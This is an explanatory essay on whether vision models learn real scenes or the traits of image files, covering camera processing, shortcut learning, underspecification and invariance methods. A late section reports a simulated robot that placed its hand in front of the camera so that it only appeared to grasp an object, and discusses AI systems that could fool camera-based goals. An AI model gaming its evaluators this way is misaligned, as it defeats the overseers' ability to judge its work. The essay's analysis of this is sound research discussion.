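# Do Vision Models Learn the Physical World or the Statistics of Image Files?

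## From a physical scene to an image file

A vision model is a computer program that takes in images or video and returns a label, a caption, a map of distances, or a list of numbers for another program to use. To build one, engineers gather a large collection of images, choose a training objective (a score for how well the program does some task on those images), and let an optimisation procedure adjust the program's internal values to improve that score. Hospitals, carmakers and photo services mostly want information from these models about the scene, meaning the physical objects, surfaces, light and events in front of the camera.

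A vision model receives a scene only as an array of numbers, which also depends on who took the picture, what device they used, and which website handled the file. Researchers disagree about whether training on such arrays teaches a model about the scene or only about how pictures of scenes usually look. The white paper *Visual General Intelligence* (Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a mug on a table. A system that has recovered the arrangement of the objects can answer questions about it, while a system that has learned only how mugs on tables usually look may answer some of them correctly, but without any guarantee.

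### One photograph, followed through

Suppose someone photographs a cup on a kitchen table with a phone. Daylight from a window reflects off the cup, the table and the wall, and a small part of it passes through the lens to the sensor. The person has already chosen to photograph this cup, clear the table, turn the handle into view and put the cup near the middle of the frame. They probably let the phone set the exposure. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, checked images from 13 common vision datasets that still had their camera settings and found that 50–80% had been taken in automatic mode.

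The sensor is a grid of light detectors, each under a red, green or blue filter, so each pixel records only one colour. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes what the phone's image processor does next. It subtracts the small signal the sensor produces even in darkness, replaces the readings of dead pixels with neighbouring values, and brightens the corners, where less light arrives. It then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the surrounding pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are interpolated. It divides each colour channel by an estimate of the colour of the light, so that a white cup looks white under a yellow lamp. It reduces the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels to 256 or 1,024, and it smooths out noise. Many phones apply these steps to a merged burst of frames. Google's HDR+ method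 combines between two and eight, so the picture of the cup may not show the scene as it was at any single instant.

Most processors also sharpen the image, which *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) describes as boosting its high-frequency components, the finest detail. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) points out that designers chose all these steps to please human viewers. Tastes differ, and Delbracio and colleagues report that manufacturers sometimes sell the same camera with different colour settings in different regions, often more vivid in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Two phones photographing the same cup from the same tripod would produce different arrays.

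The phone then saves the picture, usually as a JPEG. This format cuts the image into small blocks, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones. A quality factor from 1 to 100 sets how heavy the rounding is. The rounding makes the file smaller but leaves faint, regular patterns in the image.

Uploading a photo to social media alters the file again. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) passed 60,000 images through each of Facebook, X and Telegram. Facebook shrank anything wider than 720 pixels to that width, X did the same at 1,200, and Telegram capped the height at 800. A phone photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would return from Facebook at 720 by 540, with about 3% of its pixels. X recompressed at quality factor 87 and Telegram at 85, while Facebook varied between 61 and 92 depending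 on the image. *ODDN* (2024), which relies on earlier analyses, puts Facebook's resizing threshold at 2,048 pixels and adds a filtering stage whose details outsiders have not determined. Both accounts may be right, since platforms often change their processing. They suggest that the same photograph, uploaded in two different years, could produce rather different files.

Finally, someone building a dataset collects the file. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) describe how builders of labelled collections usually choose a list of classes, gather images for each class from search engines or with a camera, and annotate and sort them. For captioned collections, a crawler typically saves whatever text the web page attached to the picture. The training software decodes the JPEG, then crops and resizes it again. With an input size of 336 by 336 pixels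 and three colour values per pixel, the photo of the kitchen table is now 338,688 numbers paired with the word "cup".

### Three sources of regularity in one array

One can write the image as

x = g(s, c, p)

where s is the scene, c stands for the choices of the photographer (moment, viewpoint, framing), and p for everything the camera and later software do to the light that arrives. Regularities enter through all three. Cups rest on surfaces and hide what is behind them; that comes from s. People photograph cups upright, from slightly above, and almost never from under the table; that comes from c. Block patterns, sharpening halos and the blur of a particular resizing method come from p.

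The model receives only x during training. Suppose most of the cup pictures in a collection come from one shop's catalogue, and the shop compresses its pictures in its own way. The compression pattern then predicts the word "cup" about as well as the handle does, and nothing in the array marks the handle as part of the world and the compression pattern as part of the file. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that both the compression level and the type of camera can be predicted from the outputs of many models at rates well above chance. They distinguish processing traces (patterns left by compression, resizing or sharpening) from acquisition traces (patterns left by the camera and its settings).

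### Why one image does not fix the scene

Even a flawless record of the arriving light would leave the scene partly open. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z makes an image of height

h = f H / Z

where f is the focal length. A cup 10 cm tall at half a metre and a cup 20 cm tall at one metre give the same h. Double the size of the table and the room as well, and the whole picture is identical. *Perceiving 3D Human-Object Spatial Arrangements from a Single Image in the Wild* (2020) makes the same point with people: a tall person far away and a short person close by can cover similar regions of the image. *Any to Full* (2026), on estimating depth, notes that texture, object size and the way one thing hides another do allow a model to infer which surfaces are nearer. Absolute scale stays undetermined unless some reliable measurement supplies it.

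In practice, people and programs guess distance from familiar size. Cups are usually about 10 cm tall, so this one is probably half a metre away. The typical height is a statistic about cups that the image does not contain. Using statistics is therefore compatible with knowing the scene. Anyone who judges distance from one photograph needs expectations about the world, and the dispute is over whether a model's expectations concern cups or pictures of cups.

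Cropping makes the physical scene even harder to recover from an image. *Mitigating Perspective Distortion-induced Shape Ambiguity in Image Crops* (2023) shows that perspective stretches objects towards the edge of the frame, so two equal circles at different distances can appear the same size. Their positions in the full frame would explain this, but that information is lost when software crops out an object and discards its position.

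An object and a good picture of it can also produce the same pixels. If a life-size print of the cup stands on the table, a camera in the right spot receives nearly the same light as it would from the cup. Several groups have built tests based on this. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) collects 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and advertisements that suggest depth on flat surfaces. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) provides 26 scenes with fake holes in walls and floors, with true distances measured by a laser scanner, and reports that they easily fool methods that estimate depth from a single image. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gathers almost 3,000 scenes and finds that illusions mislead methods that use one, two or many views.

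Some of these failures count against a model more than others. If a single photograph contains a perfect illusion, any model can only guess, so a wrong answer doesn't count against it. Most street photographs contain imperfect illusions. They often show the edge of the painting, or paving joints running straight through the supposed pit, and about 40% of the pictures in *The 3D Mirage* include real people or objects on or near the illusion. With two cameras, geometry alone can often show whether the pit is real, so an error there counts more heavily against the model.

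### The models, and three terms for what can go wrong

Many of the systems in this debate contain an encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for later tasks. Ramos and colleagues sort encoders by how they learn. Supervised encoders learn from human labels, typically the object categories in the ImageNet dataset. Self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2 for images and V-JEPA for video, learn without labels, for example by predicting hidden parts of the input. Contrastive vision-language models, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn to match images with their captions. The term "vision-language model" alone refers to a language model that also takes images or video as input and answers in text.

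Depth estimators, such as MiDaS and Depth Anything, output a distance map. Generators produce pictures or video. The best known, OpenAI's Sora, has led some researchers to describe video generation as world simulation. Whether such systems are genuine models of the world is still disputed, as the survey *World Models* (2026) acknowledges.

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between what a collection of images contains and the part of the world it is meant to represent. Goldman and Tsotsos list many sources, including photographers' lighting and framing habits, the platform the pictures came from, and the years they were taken. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. For example, if a training set contains only white cups, it has a dataset bias, and using the model in a café with black cups produces a distribution shift.

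A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, so it can fail elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved to other corners, because it had learned their location. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test with the original layout can distinguish these rules. Networks tend to learn whichever predictive cue is easiest to pick up, and shape is the right one here only because people intended the task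 to be about shape.

### Three criteria

"Has the model learned the scene?" is too loose to test. It becomes testable as three separate demands.

1. The output stays the same when the file or the camera changes but the scene does not.
2. The output changes when the scene changes in a way that matters to the task.
3. Scene variables, such as depth, are present inside the model, and the model uses them.

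The second demand is necessary because a program that always answers "cup" meets the first perfectly. The first demand must also be limited to a fair range of changes, since nobody can see the cup in a nearly black photograph. Kotseruba and Tsotsos addressed this by photographing 100 tabletop scenes, ten of them with cups, from a fixed camera with hundreds of combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensitivity. Many combinations let in the same amount of light and give pictures that look almost alike, so any variation in a model's answers within such a group comes from the settings and not from lost information. The second demand can only apply to scene changes that leave some mark on the image, as the life-size print shows.

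The common tool for the third is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regressor that researchers fit to a frozen model's internal values to test what information they contain. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested both in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained without depth data. Their probe recovered depth with an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for a copy of the network with random weights. They then altered the internal values so that the probe would read a different depth map, and the generated picture shifted towards the new map (a median error of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for a null baseline), which is evidence that the model uses the depth information. The main weakness is that the "true" depths were estimates from another model, MiDaS,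 so strictly the experiment shows agreement with those estimates.

| Kind of evidence | Criterion | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recompressing files, swapping cameras | 1 | Direct, if the scene really is constant |
| Removing cues, or making two cues such as shape and texture point to different answers | 2 | Shows which cue drives the output |
| Comparing a model's surprise at possible and impossible events in video | 2 | Extends the test to physical behaviour |
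| Linear probes | 3 | Presence only |
| Altering internal values | 3 | Use |
| Accuracy under distribution shift; failures in deployed systems | 1 and 2 | Scene and file often change together, so the cause stays uncertain |
| Theory; studies of datasets | None directly | Tells which regularities a model could have learned |

### Three answers in the literature

One answer is that models learn surface regularities. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (Jo and Bengio, 2017) tried to explain why convolutional networks, then the standard design, did extremely well on new test images but failed when tiny changes were chosen to mislead them. It proposed that ordinary test images share low-level statistics with the training images, so a network can score well using those statistics alone, without learning what objects are. To test this, Jo and Bengio filtered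 the images to change their statistics while keeping their content recognisable. The gap in performance between versions reached 28%. This worst-case result shows that networks of that time tended to rely on such statistics, but not that they learned nothing else.

The opposite answer is that prediction at sufficient scale forces a model to represent the scene. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that fewer internal representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so larger models with broader training should converge, and that what they converge on is a statistical model of the reality behind the data. They give a derivation for an idealised case. A contrastive learner that judges whether two observations occur close together in time ends up with a similarity score equal, up to a constant, to

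K(a, b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

that is, how much more likely a becomes once b is present. If each observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world, the same score holds for the events themselves, and so it is the same for pictures and for text. Huh and his co-authors state the catch openly: the argument strictly holds only for that one-to-one case. A photograph is not one, as the two cups show.

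Huh and colleagues' measurements also need careful interpretation. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on other tasks resembled each other more, and better language models agreed more closely with vision models about which items are similar. But the agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) then showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some popular similarity measures rise with model size even for unrelated representations. After they corrected for chance, most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. Agreement about which items are close neighbours survived, and this was mainly what Huh and colleagues had measured.

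So some real agreement remains, though it is narrower than the hypothesis claims and has more than one possible explanation. File patterns can hardly explain why a text-only language model agrees with an image encoder, since text has no pixels, but shared human habits can, because people photograph and write about the same things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection that without an account of what determines a representation's content, we risk mistaking spurious correlation for the real thing. A stronger version of the hypothesis may have to consider what the representation does in a task.

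The remaining answer is that models learn a mixture of the two, in proportions set by their training data and objective. *NewtPhys* (2026) tested how well encoders support predictions of physical maps. MiDaS, whose training uses depth, did better than DeiT and SAM, two other supervised models with similar architectures, though none of the models came close to practical use. In the experiments of Ramos and colleagues, contrastive vision-language models were the most sensitive to camera and file traces. They suggest this may be because these models train without strong augmentation, the random changes of colour, blur and crop that other methods apply. The mixture answer is informative only if we can use it to predict which training gives which mixture. If Ramos and colleagues are right, a contrastive model trained with strong augmentation should carry weaker traces.

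## What the training objective can and cannot determine

Predicting which cues a model will learn starts with the score that its training improves. In most cases this score comes from empirical risk minimisation. The engineer has n examples, each an image xᵢ with a target yᵢ (a class name, a caption, or a hidden patch of the same picture), and a loss ℓ that measures how far an output lies from its target. Training looks for the function f with the smallest average loss:

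R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

With enough examples, this average comes close to the expected loss on new pictures from the same source. The loss does not reflect where a cue comes from.

Classifiers are usually trained with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The lowest possible average loss is the uncertainty about the label y that remains after seeing the image x. An extra cue lowers this minimum unless the other cues already contain all its information about y, in which case the minimum stays the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the consequence with a collection of images in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails to recognize an obvious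 cow on a beach.

### Two cues, worked through

Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of cups and bowls. A shape cue, such as the handle, points to the right class in 90% of the pictures. The background does so in 95%, because most of the cups stand on wooden tables and most of the bowls on white cloth. Within each class, the two cues err independently. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of "cup" as a simple sum:

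log [ P(cup | shape, background) / P(bowl | shape, background) ] = ± log(0.90/0.10) ± log(0.95/0.05) = ± 2.20 ± 2.94

Each term is positive if its cue points to "cup" and negative if it points to "bowl".

| Shape points to | Background points to | Share of pictures | Log-odds of "cup" | Probability of "cup" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cup | cup | 43% | +5.14 | 99.4% |
| cup | bowl | 7% | −0.75 | 32% |
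| bowl | cup | 7% | +0.75 | 68% |
| bowl | bowl | 43% | −5.14 | 0.6% |

When background and shape disagree, the background term is larger, so the best possible classifier always follows the background and scores 95%. In a café where cups and bowls stand equally often on wood and on cloth, its accuracy would fall to 50%, no better than chance. A classifier that used only shape would score 90% on both the original collection and the café pictures. An engineer who compared the two on held-out pictures from the original collection would choose the wrong one, because it scores five points higher there.

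Any cue that errs independently of shape could take the place of the background, including a shop's compression pattern. The best classifier still uses shape to set its probabilities. When the background points to "cup", the probability of "cup" is 99.4% if the shape agrees and 68% if it disagrees. Using both cues lowers the average log loss to 0.17 bits per picture, from 0.29 with the background alone. A network could therefore contain the shape cue, where a linear probe would find it, even though the shape never changes an answer.

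### When the loss does not settle the choice

In the example, the network relies on the background because it is the better predictor. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows that a network can rely on a simple cue even when it is the worse predictor. The paper counts a cue as simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces. In the paper's artificial data, one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, while along others the classes alternate in seven bands. The single-cut cue was right 95% of the time and every banded cue was right 100% of the time. The networks scored about 95% on test data and fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the simple cue. Networks of the same kind reached 100% when the simple cue was absent, so they could learn the bands.

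Shah and colleagues also made an image version, in which a handwritten 0 or 1 sits above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard architectures used only the digit, and scrambling the photographs made no difference to any of them, even though one, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues prove a limited version of this. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on data with one single-cut coordinate, one three-band coordinate (both perfectly predictive) and many coordinates of pure noise. After a few steps, the weights on the single-cut coordinate exceed those on the three-band one by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of coordinates. Photographs don't come with a list of such coordinates, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*,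 point out that the earlier evidence rests on semi-synthetic data because the field lacked a general definition of a feature. They supply one, again for networks with one hidden layer. Applying these results to shortcuts in real photographs requires the further premise that misleading cues tend to be the simple ones, which Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis. Measurements of how much models depend on backgrounds and textures give it some support.

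A network's early preference for a simple cue does not always last. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) tracked a network as it trained on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted so that colour correlates with the label. The network quickly learned to use colour and only later came to rely mainly on the digit's shape. Noise in the images increased its reliance on colour, while smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) reduced it. Their theory predicts that using the whole dataset at each step favours shortcuts and that small batches favour the correct feature. It assumes that the network has already formed two separate subnetworks, one for the shortcut and one for the correct feature.

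This appears to conflict with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks also trained on small batches but never moved on to the bands. Memorisation may explain the difference. In the experiment with the 95% cue, the networks got 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples right but only about 95% of the test examples, so they had probably memorised the exceptions. Once a network has memorised the exceptions, little loss remains to push it towards a harder cue.

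Sometimes the candidate rules score equally well, as with the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification and distinguish it from the case of the cups and bowls. When a misleading cue really improves the training score, every well-trained model should share the defect. When many functions reach the same score, an accident such as the random starting weights determines which one the model learns.

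Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a patient stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately, so two pairs of values can fit the counts equally well and predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Changing the brightness raised the standard deviation only to 0.3 points, so the effect depends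 on the type of change.

In a medical example that bears more directly on the camera, the same group trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between copies on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007, though with only 287 images from the new camera). Two copies whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types differed markedly in reliability on the new one. The training data did not determine how a network should treat an unfamiliar camera. With underspecification, unlike with the cups and bowls, an engineer who finds a way to require the right behaviour need not give up any ordinary accuracy.

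### Learning without labels

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each factor behind the images, such as an object's position or the colour of the light, has its own number. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that training on images alone, without labels, cannot guarantee such a representation. If two or more independent factors generate the images, there are infinitely many ways to recode those factors so that every new factor mixes all the old ones, but the new factors have exactly the same probability distribution as the old.

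Take the brightness of a lamp, a, and the sensitivity of a camera, b, and suppose both follow the same bell curve independently. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as a and b. A world that varies in u and v can therefore produce the same collection of pictures as one that varies in a and b. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot determine which world produced them, so it cannot determine which direction corresponds to the lamp and which to the camera.

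The theorem assumes independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. It assumes nothing else about the data and nothing about the learner. Real images have structure that a well-chosen method might exploit, and Locatello and colleagues mention known relations between samples, such as frames of a video. The theorem also does not imply that a model lacks information about the scene. The recoding is reversible, so someone who knows a and b for some of the pictures can fit a readout that recovers them from u and v.

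Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. They found that the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good runs without labels for the true factors.

### Two remedies and what they cost

Both main remedies add information about where the examples came from. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping the data in separate environments, such as different places, times or instruments, and looking for relations that hold in all of them. Engineers usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys this information.

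Suppose the cups and bowls came from two websites. The background was right 98% of the time on one and 92% on the other, and shape was right 90% of the time on both. The correct weight for the background is log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 on the first site and log(0.92/0.08) = 2.44 on the second. The correct weight for shape is 2.20 on both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for an internal representation Φ on which one final classifier w is the best choice in every environment at once:

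minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises Rₑ(·∘Φ) for every environment e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Any representation that lets the background through would need a different w for each site, so only shape satisfies the condition. Because this problem is hard to solve directly, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

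The penalty is zero when no small rescaling of the model's output would reduce the loss in that environment, and λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy.

The method needs environments that differ in the misleading cue and agree in the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for linear models requires more environments as the number of input dimensions grows. They had no guarantee for non-linear models, but they report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

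Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, are more pessimistic. They assume normally distributed features and unlimited data from each environment. In the linear case, IRM succeeds if there are more environments than dimensions of changeable features. With fewer, a classifier that uses only changeable features can have a lower training loss than the right one. In the non-linear case, there is a function that is almost identical to the right one on the training data but behaves like ordinary empirical risk minimisation on sufficiently different data. If the misleading correlation reverses, its accuracy falls almost to zero. The proof shows that this function exists, but not whether training would find it. Still, photographs vary in background, framing, lens, compression and much else, and it is hard to imagine a collection with more labelled environments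 than dimensions of variation.

Experimental results support the pessimistic view. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried the original IRM code on coloured digits with two ways of forming environments. It reports that IRM never beat ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation), while removing the colour solved the problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives under identical conditions and found that none outperformed it when it was run carefully. The average accuracy of ordinary training over seven datasets was 63.8%, 67.0% or 68.9%, depending on the rule for choosing the final model, and the rule that gave the highest figure required data from the test domain. On a later version of that benchmark, *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution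 Generalization* (2022) lists average accuracies over six datasets of 70.9% for ordinary training, 70.6% for IRM and 70.1% for worst-group training.

Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, divides the examples into groups g and minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

minimise over f the maximum over g of R_g(f)

The cups and bowls would form four groups, one for each combination of object and background. The background rule gets everything right in the two groups where background and object match and everything wrong in the other two. Shape is right 90% of the time in all four, so its worst error is 10%, against 100% for the background rule. This result depends on the choice of groups. If the groups were the two websites, the background rule's worst error would be 8% and shape's 10%, so training would again favour the background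 rule. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under technical conditions, minimising the worst environment's error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors.

The method also has difficulty with large networks. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, observed that a network able to fit every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the method has almost nothing left to reduce. The poor results appear only on new examples. Stopping training early or heavily penalising large weights raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. This is the best evidence that the approach can work, but the researchers already knew the misleading cue in these cases.

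Recent methods seem to need less help from group labels. On Waterbirds, a test set whose backgrounds can suggest the wrong type of bird, *SAGE* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% for worst-group training and 88.7% for DISC, which uses no group labels. But methods that train without group labels can still benefit from them in such comparisons. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, chose the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to measure.

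The gains can also be fragile. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that leading methods fail when the examples within a minority group differ between training and testing, even if the researchers only split the same dataset differently. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that minority groups are often too small to show how varied their members are, and that they shrink further with each additional misleading cue. Two classes and ten yes-or-no cues make 2,048 groups. Camera model and compression level might be easier to group by, because files often record them, but an engineer still has to suspect a cue before forming groups around it.

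### The scene as a common cause

People who expect models to learn the scene can reasonably object that the cups-and-bowls task is too small. If there is a second shape cue, such as the curve of the rim, that is also right 90% of the time and independent of the others, the two shape cues outweigh the background when they agree, by 4.39 to 2.94 in log-odds. The best classifier then scores 98% in training and 90% after the background becomes uninformative. This happens without changing the objective or labelling any groups, because the scene contains more independent evidence than the background.

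Richer targets strengthen the argument. Take again the small cup and the one twice as tall and twice as far away, which a still photograph cannot tell apart. If the camera moves sideways by a distance t, each object shifts across the image by

shift = f t / Z

where f is the focal length and Z the distance. The nearer cup shifts twice as far. A model that predicts later frames well must register something that differs between the two cups. It might register only speed across the image and never anything like distance, but for a camera moving at a steady speed the one is proportional to the inverse of the other. (Absolute size remains open, since doubling the whole room and the camera's movement gives the same video.)

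The Platonic Representation Hypothesis extends this to every kind of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the underlying idea that images, text and brain activity are all projections of one reality, Z. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a more formal version, which assumes a shared space of hidden causes and, for each kind of data, a generator that turns those causes into observations. Learning then means inferring the causes from the observations. The hypothesis is appealing because compression affects a photograph but normally doesn't affect what somebody writes about the cup, so a model that has to match the two gains little from representing compression and a lot from representing the cup. With enough kinds of data, only information about the world should remain useful.

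The weakness in common-cause reasoning is that two observations rarely share only the scene. Frames of one video come from the same camera and pass through the same compression, so a model that predicts one frame from another benefits from recording details of the camera and compression too. A photograph and its caption often come from the same website. If a shop has its own way of compressing pictures and its own style of caption, a model trained to match the two benefits from learning the compression pattern. Common-cause reasoning therefore gives reason to expect a model to learn whatever the observations share, and how much of that is the scene depends on how varied the cameras, sites and photographers are.

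*A Unifying Framework* states the convergence only "up to some transform". If that transform can be any reversible recoding, Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies, and the lamp and the camera may stay mixed. Many methods for comparing representations allow only shifts, rescalings and rotations, but a rotation alone can turn a and b into u and v.

Two replies question what the models are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data align but rejects Huh and colleagues' Platonic explanation, in which the underlying reality is a probability distribution over events. It argues that representations cannot converge to a distribution, because a distribution is not a representation. This objection seems partly a matter of wording, because Huh and colleagues do specify a target, a pattern of similarities between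 events, that a representation could match more or less closely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds no consensus about what models converge on. It adds that better models resemble each other more only when resemblance is measured by the overlap between nearest neighbours, which fits what Gröger and colleagues found when they corrected for chance.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises an older philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. Suppose some internal state of a model occurs whenever the input shows a cup or a good picture of a cup. The state could represent cups, or it could represent cups-or-pictures-of-cups. Measuring how representations vary together cannot settle which, since two models may agree perfectly and both have the broader category. Ordinary training labels often cannot settle it either.

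### What a label points to

The person who labels a picture "strawberry" usually sees only the picture. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) examines the consequences for an advanced AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam. During training, one person places objects on the pedestal and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry. A chain of causes leads from the strawberry farm to the fruit on the pedestal, to what the second person sees and judges, and then to the button. The designers want the AI to learn the concept of the fruit, but the training labels record only whether the button was pressed.

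Concepts closer to the button fit the data better because they also account for the labeller's mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples are plastic strawberries that fool the labeller. The rule "it is a strawberry" disagrees with the labels 20 times, and the rule "it looks like a strawberry to this person" never does. Empirical risk minimisation favours the second rule if the model can express it. Yudkowsky gives a further example, in which the labeller slips on a banana peel and accidentally marks a scarf as a strawberry. The best predictor of the labels would then have to account for banana peels on the floor.

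A full model of the labeller's psychology is a lot to expect of an image classifier, and Yudkowsky suggests that the problem might appear only once a system understands people well enough. A weaker version of the problem can arise without such a model. If every label depends only on how things look, then "strawberry" and "looks like a strawberry" agree on the whole training set and give the same loss. Yudkowsky's other example is a system that has to make a glove present. If its goal concerns images, it can succeed by putting a monitor in front of its own camera and displaying a glove. A system that only perceives can make a related mistake, as when driving software takes a picture for an object on the road.

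In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents in simulated worlds without giving them a written goal. Non-experts compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned to do what they preferred. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and some complex new behaviours took only about an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's 2017 announcement of the work describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

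The cause was the ambiguity of a single view, in which a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it. Nothing suggests that the agent knew about its evaluators. It only had to happen on a position they approved of, and their approval then reinforced it. The case is an anecdote, so we can't infer from it how common such behaviour is, but it shows that the weaker version of Yudkowsky's problem can arise with quite simple systems. The white lines fixed the problem by improving the evaluators' view, but the agent still learned from how things looked to them.

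More general answers each have a known weakness. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on the same problem, considers a system that learns to build bridges from examples. Those examples could include counterexamples in which somebody plays a video of bridge-building in front of the camera, but nobody can list every possible deception in advance, especially for a system that keeps learning.

A better proposal in the essay is to let the system learn a model of the world without any goal, and then train the classifier on the state of that model instead of on the camera image. The classifier would then reject a video of a bridge because the modelled world contains no bridge. This assumes that the world model distinguishes bridges from videos of bridges, which is the point in dispute. Even if it does, another rule fits the labels at least as well: "the particular situations that people labelled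 as bridge-building". No counterexample can exclude that rule, because it would need both a positive and a negative label. People could instead judge the system's hypotheses directly, using imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything, but someone would first have to translate the learned model into terms people can understand.

Yudkowsky considers having the system ask its designers whether they meant strawberries or things that people take for strawberries. It would have to ask in words or detailed descriptions, because an experiment would give the wrong answer. If it presented a convincing plastic strawberry, the labeller would press the button. Designers could also keep the system close to what it saw in training, with the same brand of fruit from the same supermarket, but this would make it much less useful. Or they could forbid explanations that involve the labeller. He worries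 that such an explanation might reappear as some very complicated property of the object on the pedestal, though he thinks the problem may be solvable and suggests testing solutions on a toy model whose labeller makes regular mistakes.

For models that only perceive, engineers can sometimes get labels from a source other than the image. *Stereo Anywhere* uses distances measured by laser, which a painted hole does not affect, so a model that treats the painting as a real hole gets a worse score. But no scanner can measure whether an object is a strawberry, and the same is true of most categories that people want vision models to recognize.

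## What photo collections and television footage record besides the world

For most categories, a model learns only from a collection of labeled images, so what it learns depends on how people put that collection together. Torralba and Efros tested such collections in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) with a game they called "Name That Dataset", in which the player sees a picture and has to name the dataset it came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world, nobody could do better than guess.

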